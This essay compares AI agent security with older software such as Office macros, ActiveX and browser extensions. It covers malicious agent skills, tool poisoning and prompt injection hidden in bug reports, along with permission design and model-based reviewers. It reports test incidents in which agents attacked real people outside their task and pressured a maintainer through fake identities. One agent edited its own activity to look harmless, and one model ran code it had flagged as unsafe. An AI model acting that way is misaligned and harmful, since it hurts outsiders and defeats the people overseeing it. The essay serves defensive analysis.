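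These replies are convincing for work with a clear boundary, such as editing one website. They are weaker for an assistant that must handle whatever arrives in an inbox, and makers have sometimes loosened their own limits to keep a product usable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside the virtual machine, but whenever the machine failed to start properly, the agent could not respond. Anthropic then moved the part that directs the agent outside the machine and kept the code the agent writes inside, a change it says made little difference to security. It also moved out the MCP servers that people install on their own computers, because some need to work with other programs there. Anthropic now treats those servers like any other software a user chooses to install.

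## Where the comparison between scripts and AI agents holds and fails

Anyone who treats a local MCP server like any other installed program assumes that rules made for ordinary software also suit an agent's tools. Several researchers have compared agents with older software, but they were thinking of different parts of its history.

### What the published comparisons rest on

Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious agent skills, liken the market for skills to that for browser extensions "circa 2012". They sorted the 157 into three levels by how many attack techniques each used and how well it hid them. About 78 percent fell in the middle level and 6 percent in the top one. They write that extensions looked similar in 2012, roughly two years before advanced attackers began to target them at scale.

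The 2012 date has little support. Liu and colleagues give no figures for extensions in that year, and the source they cite is *Hardening the security analysis of browser extensions* (Eriksson, Picazo-Sanchez and Sabelfeld, 2022). Its abstract reports that 1,349 extensions were vulnerable to attack by other extensions and that 4,410 stole traffic, but does not mention 2012. The pattern among skills also depends heavily on one publisher, who made 85 of the 157. Only 35 skills fell outside the middle level, so at least 50 of that publisher's skills were in it.

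*Agent Skills in the Wild* compares designs instead of dates. Its table also covers software packages and MCP servers, but these are the main entries for extensions, skills and IDE plugins, which are add-ons for the programs in which developers write code:

| | Browser extensions | IDE plugins | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs | In a sandbox | With full access | With full access |
| Vetting | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal |
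| Autonomy | None | Low | High |
| Open to attack through | Web pages, network | Files, network | Files, network, language model |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The first column fits Chrome, but Firefox extensions ran without a sandbox until 2017. A skill has about as much authority as those Firefox extensions had, but it lacks the volunteers who reviewed each new version for Mozilla.

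In *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, Newman goes further back, to Windows 95, where any program could change any data on the computer. Microsoft could not stop this without breaking thousands of programs that relied on it. Antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. When they began checking for program files that had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused space inside the file. Microsoft eventually moved everybody to a different line of operating systems that began with Windows NT.

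Newman's examples are viruses in program files, not macros or ActiveX controls. The new operating systems helped much less against macros because they left the user's own documents exposed. Newman also points out that computer scientists in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, and the hard part was getting people to move to one. The situation with AI agents is more worrying because, he writes, nobody knows how to make them secure by design, and the published techniques either restrict them severely or only make attacks harder.

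Rehberger, in *MCP*, mentions ActiveX only in passing. Seeing an agent request a list of tools from an MCP server reminded him of COM, the Windows component system on which ActiveX was built, where a program queries a component for its functions. The requests are similar, but a Windows program did not treat a component's list of functions as instructions, whereas an agent can follow instructions hidden in a tool's description, an attack called tool poisoning. Rehberger explains that a hostile server can therefore take over a conversation before the agent has used any of its tools.

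The best evidence for the comparison comes from an IBM paper, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026). It describes attacks that IBM's researchers carried out in 2025 on two proprietary agent products, and a review of OpenClaw's code from February 2026. The paper concludes that many weaknesses in agents belong to classes that security researchers have long known.

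One of the products helped programmers fix bugs reported on GitHub. It could run only commands on an approved list, and its developers had banned some dangerous options of those commands. But they had overlooked other options that had the same effect, so anyone able to post a bug report could get the agent to run whatever they liked on its host computer. From there, the researchers could reach stored copies of other projects' code.

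An incomplete filter and a badly isolated host would be flaws in any program. The new part was that the attacker only had to write instructions in the bug report. Formatting could hide those instructions from the programmer who asked the agent to look at the report, yet the developers regarded that request as consent to anything the agent did. Two tests are too few to establish how common such flaws are, but they show that a company's stricter development process does not necessarily remove them.

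### Instructions in ordinary text

Office can block macros because they are stored in a separate part of the file, and a user can still read the document with them switched off. An agent skill cannot be divided this way because its written instructions are what make it work.

Liu and colleagues found one malicious skill that forbids the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. Another is a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that tell the agent to run a "backup" script, which sends the user's files to a stranger. A programmer skimming the file might take the backup step for a sensible precaution.

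Confusing data with instructions is an old problem, however, and engineers have dealt with earlier forms of it. Lawrence, in *AI Injection Attacks*, starts with the buffer overrun. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so the processor could run an attacker's excess data as code. About twenty years ago, processors gained the ability to refuse to run parts of memory that the system marks as data. Web pages mix text and scripts in much the same way, which led to cross-site scripting. Browser makers responded with filters and Content Security Policy, which Chrome later required for extensions.

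All these repairs work without interpreting the content. A processor checks where bytes are stored, and a browser checks which source a script came from. Chrome could ban scripts in an extension's HTML because developers could move them to separate files. But a manager who asks an agent to deal with a supplier's email wants it to act on some sentences and ignore others in the same message. Lawrence says he does not know whether a language model could keep instructions and data apart. CaMeL separates them outside the model, but then it can't do tasks like this one.

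Sorting text by its source does not help much either. SmartScreen, the Microsoft service Lawrence works on, blocks websites known for phishing or malware, but would probably not recognise one that attacks agents. A list of trustworthy sites would fail too, because reputable sites carry comments and advertisements written by strangers.

This difference is real, and nobody has a general fix for it. But attackers relied on persuasive text long before there were agents. They used Office documents to instruct people to click "Enable Content", and ClickFix pages to give people instructions too. An attacker had to fool the user before the macro could run, but can give instructions to an agent directly.

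### Permissions that depend on the request

Unlike the developer of the recipe extension, an agent's developer cannot list in advance the permissions it will need. In one of Lawrence's examples, a user wants an agent to book a restaurant table, order flowers and email his wife a calendar reminder. The agent needs access to his payment details, mailbox and calendar, but might need none of them for his next request.

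A skill can declare permissions in its instruction file. *Agent Skills in the Wild* gives the example of a skill for checking code for security problems that declares permission to read files and run shell commands. Permission to run shell commands covers nearly everything the user can do, so the skill would have far more authority than it needs even if the declaration were strictly enforced.

But manifests never suited general-purpose extensions such as ad blockers either, and permissions need not be settled at installation. Roesner and colleagues designed a camera button that granted access at the moment of use, and Chrome's agent draws up its list of sites after the user makes a request. Eykholt and colleagues recommend the same approach for tools in general. The system would decide on each use based on who the user is, who owns the code or data, how sensitive it is and what the task requires.

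That answers most of the objection, at least for tasks whose boundaries somebody can state. But the rules are hard to write. OpenClaw lets users set them for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and has complicated provisions for which rule takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that people may loosen the rules or get them wrong. An automatic audit may miss these mistakes, because a rule can be valid and still not be what the user meant. If a model writes the rules instead, as it partly does in Chrome, it can misjudge the task. An extension manifest that listed too many permissions at least listed the same ones every time, so a reviewer could find the problem.

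### The same words under another model

A signed macro normally does the same thing given the same input and circumstances. A signature on a skill would show that its text hasn't changed, but the agent's actions would also depend on the model. In the MalSkillBench tests, attacks through written instructions worked less reliably than attacks through code.

*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) points out that engineers looking for a fault could trace what traditional software did to a particular path through its code, but they cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

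Signatures never guaranteed how code would behave. An ActiveX control marked "safe for scripting" kept its valid signature even when a hostile page called it, and the veterinary practice's macro leaked the salary file without any change to its code. A signature on an AI agent's skill would likewise identify the publisher and show that the skill had not been altered, without guaranteeing that it was safe to use.

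The loss is greater for testing. A store might approve a skill after testing it with one model, and a user might then run it with another. A new version of the same model may also change how the skill behaves, even though the skill's publisher has changed nothing. The store could repeat its tests for each new model, but with tens of thousands of skills this would take far more work than checking each file once. Even then, a skill that was harmless in one run might not be harmless in the next.

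### Harm without an attacker

Hostile macros, stolen extensions and prompt injections all begin with an attacker who wants to misuse somebody's authority. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents misuse their authority with no attacker involved.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. To measure their full abilities, it gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally prevent their use in cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that were outside the test and aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model took those 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment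 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had made mistakes in some task descriptions, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, and no one had specifically told it to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs it acted this way even though it had the information it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

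The model may also have thought the people were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar, though less pronounced, results in models from several companies.

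These experiments do not show how often agents do such things in ordinary use. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the question matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks.

Software could always do damage without an attacker. Laminack's two ActiveX controls could together erase a disk, though neither was malicious, and Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors. A limit on network connections works regardless of why a program tries to connect. Least privilege applies unchanged to AISI's agents, which used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools rather than breaking out of their sandbox. AISI now intends to grant such access only where somebody can justify it.

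Other controls do not carry over so easily. Checking the publisher does not help when the agent comes from a reputable company and nobody has hijacked it. Human approval is also less dependable, because an agent, unlike a faulty macro, can argue with the person who stops it. When somebody questioned the agent's code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer did not give in, but AISI notes that in several cases only people's vigilance kept the agent from succeeding.

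### Agents as employees

An agent that can be persuaded, makes mistakes and looks for ways around a refusal seems more like a person than a macro. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat models as "insider risks", as they do employees with access to important systems. He doesn't assume that models are malicious, but argues that any capable actor with such access may make a mistake or fall under somebody else's control.

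Companies already limit what insiders can do by giving each person an identity, restricting their access, keeping logs and dividing systems so that one compromised account does not expose everything. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants the same for models, with the controls outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) counts seven rules in his proposal, including the emergency brake. Microsoft sells software for containing agents, so the proposal also suits its business.

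Based on their tests, Eykholt and colleagues similarly described an agent as a "controllable insider". In the GitHub product, the company's existing monitoring did not flag the attack because the suspicious activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

An AI agent is more like an employee than a browser extension in two ways. Agents and employees both need different access for different tasks, and both can do harm with nobody else involved. But companies don't rely on access controls alone to keep employees honest. Employees can also lose their jobs or go to prison, which is the kind of accountability Microsoft once hoped would restrain the publishers of ActiveX controls. Neither threat works on a model in the same way.

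A trick that fools one employee may fail on the next, but every copy of a model is likely to share the same weakness. Attackers can also practise on a model in private, whereas someone who sent the same employee fifty versions of a phishing email would probably be noticed. Anybody could use the GitHub assistant on a project of their own, and it posted detailed replies even when an injection failed, so an attacker could improve the wording before trying it on a valuable target.

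The insider comparison is also of limited use for skills and connectors. These can give an agent new abilities that come from strangers and contain hidden instructions, and companies do not usually let employees acquire abilities that way. The history of extension stores is a better guide to which skills to allow, while the insider comparison is more useful for deciding what the agent may do once it has them.

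### Models as reviewers

Defenders now have software that can read instructions and code and form some judgement of their purpose, which vendors lacked in the 1990s. Mozilla's developers once waited weeks or months for a person to review an extension. A model can do a first review much faster, and can also monitor another agent at work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the largest published example, four tests, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

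Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an agent search for tests that might have had internet access, then scanning the roughly 141,000 transcripts this produced. The search missed some transcripts, including the fourth incident's. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute each, one person working full time would need more than 75 years to read the 9.2 million.

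Claude found all four known incidents again, and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody knows whether it missed a fifth. The first search is a warning, because a reviewer cannot find incidents in transcripts it never receives.

In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, auto mode caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers. The evidence on skills is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that, in a test on 300 skills, 99.6 percent of those their detection process called malicious really were. But half of the 300 were malicious, compared with far fewer than one in a hundred in the registries, and the harmless half came from skills in which the first scan had found nothing suspicious. A store would have to judge much more doubtful cases. The process also involved running the skills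 and having two researchers check the results, so the language model was only partly responsible for the accuracy.

A model's judgement that an action is unsafe is of little use if nothing stops the action. In the second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the model identified some code as potentially unsafe and then ran it anyway. Mythos 5 similarly attacked people after saying that an attack would harm them. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to stop an action, as auto mode's classifier can, and should be separate from the agent proposing it.

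Even a separate reviewer can be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that an agent's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a reviewer may accept the claim that the victims are not real. Nadella recommends using models to test one another, but fears that a company could end up with one opaque model monitoring another. Newman expects attackers to use models to generate new versions of an attack as fast as defenders block the old ones.

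In AISI's incident, general security monitoring raised the first alarm when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents' unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is still running.
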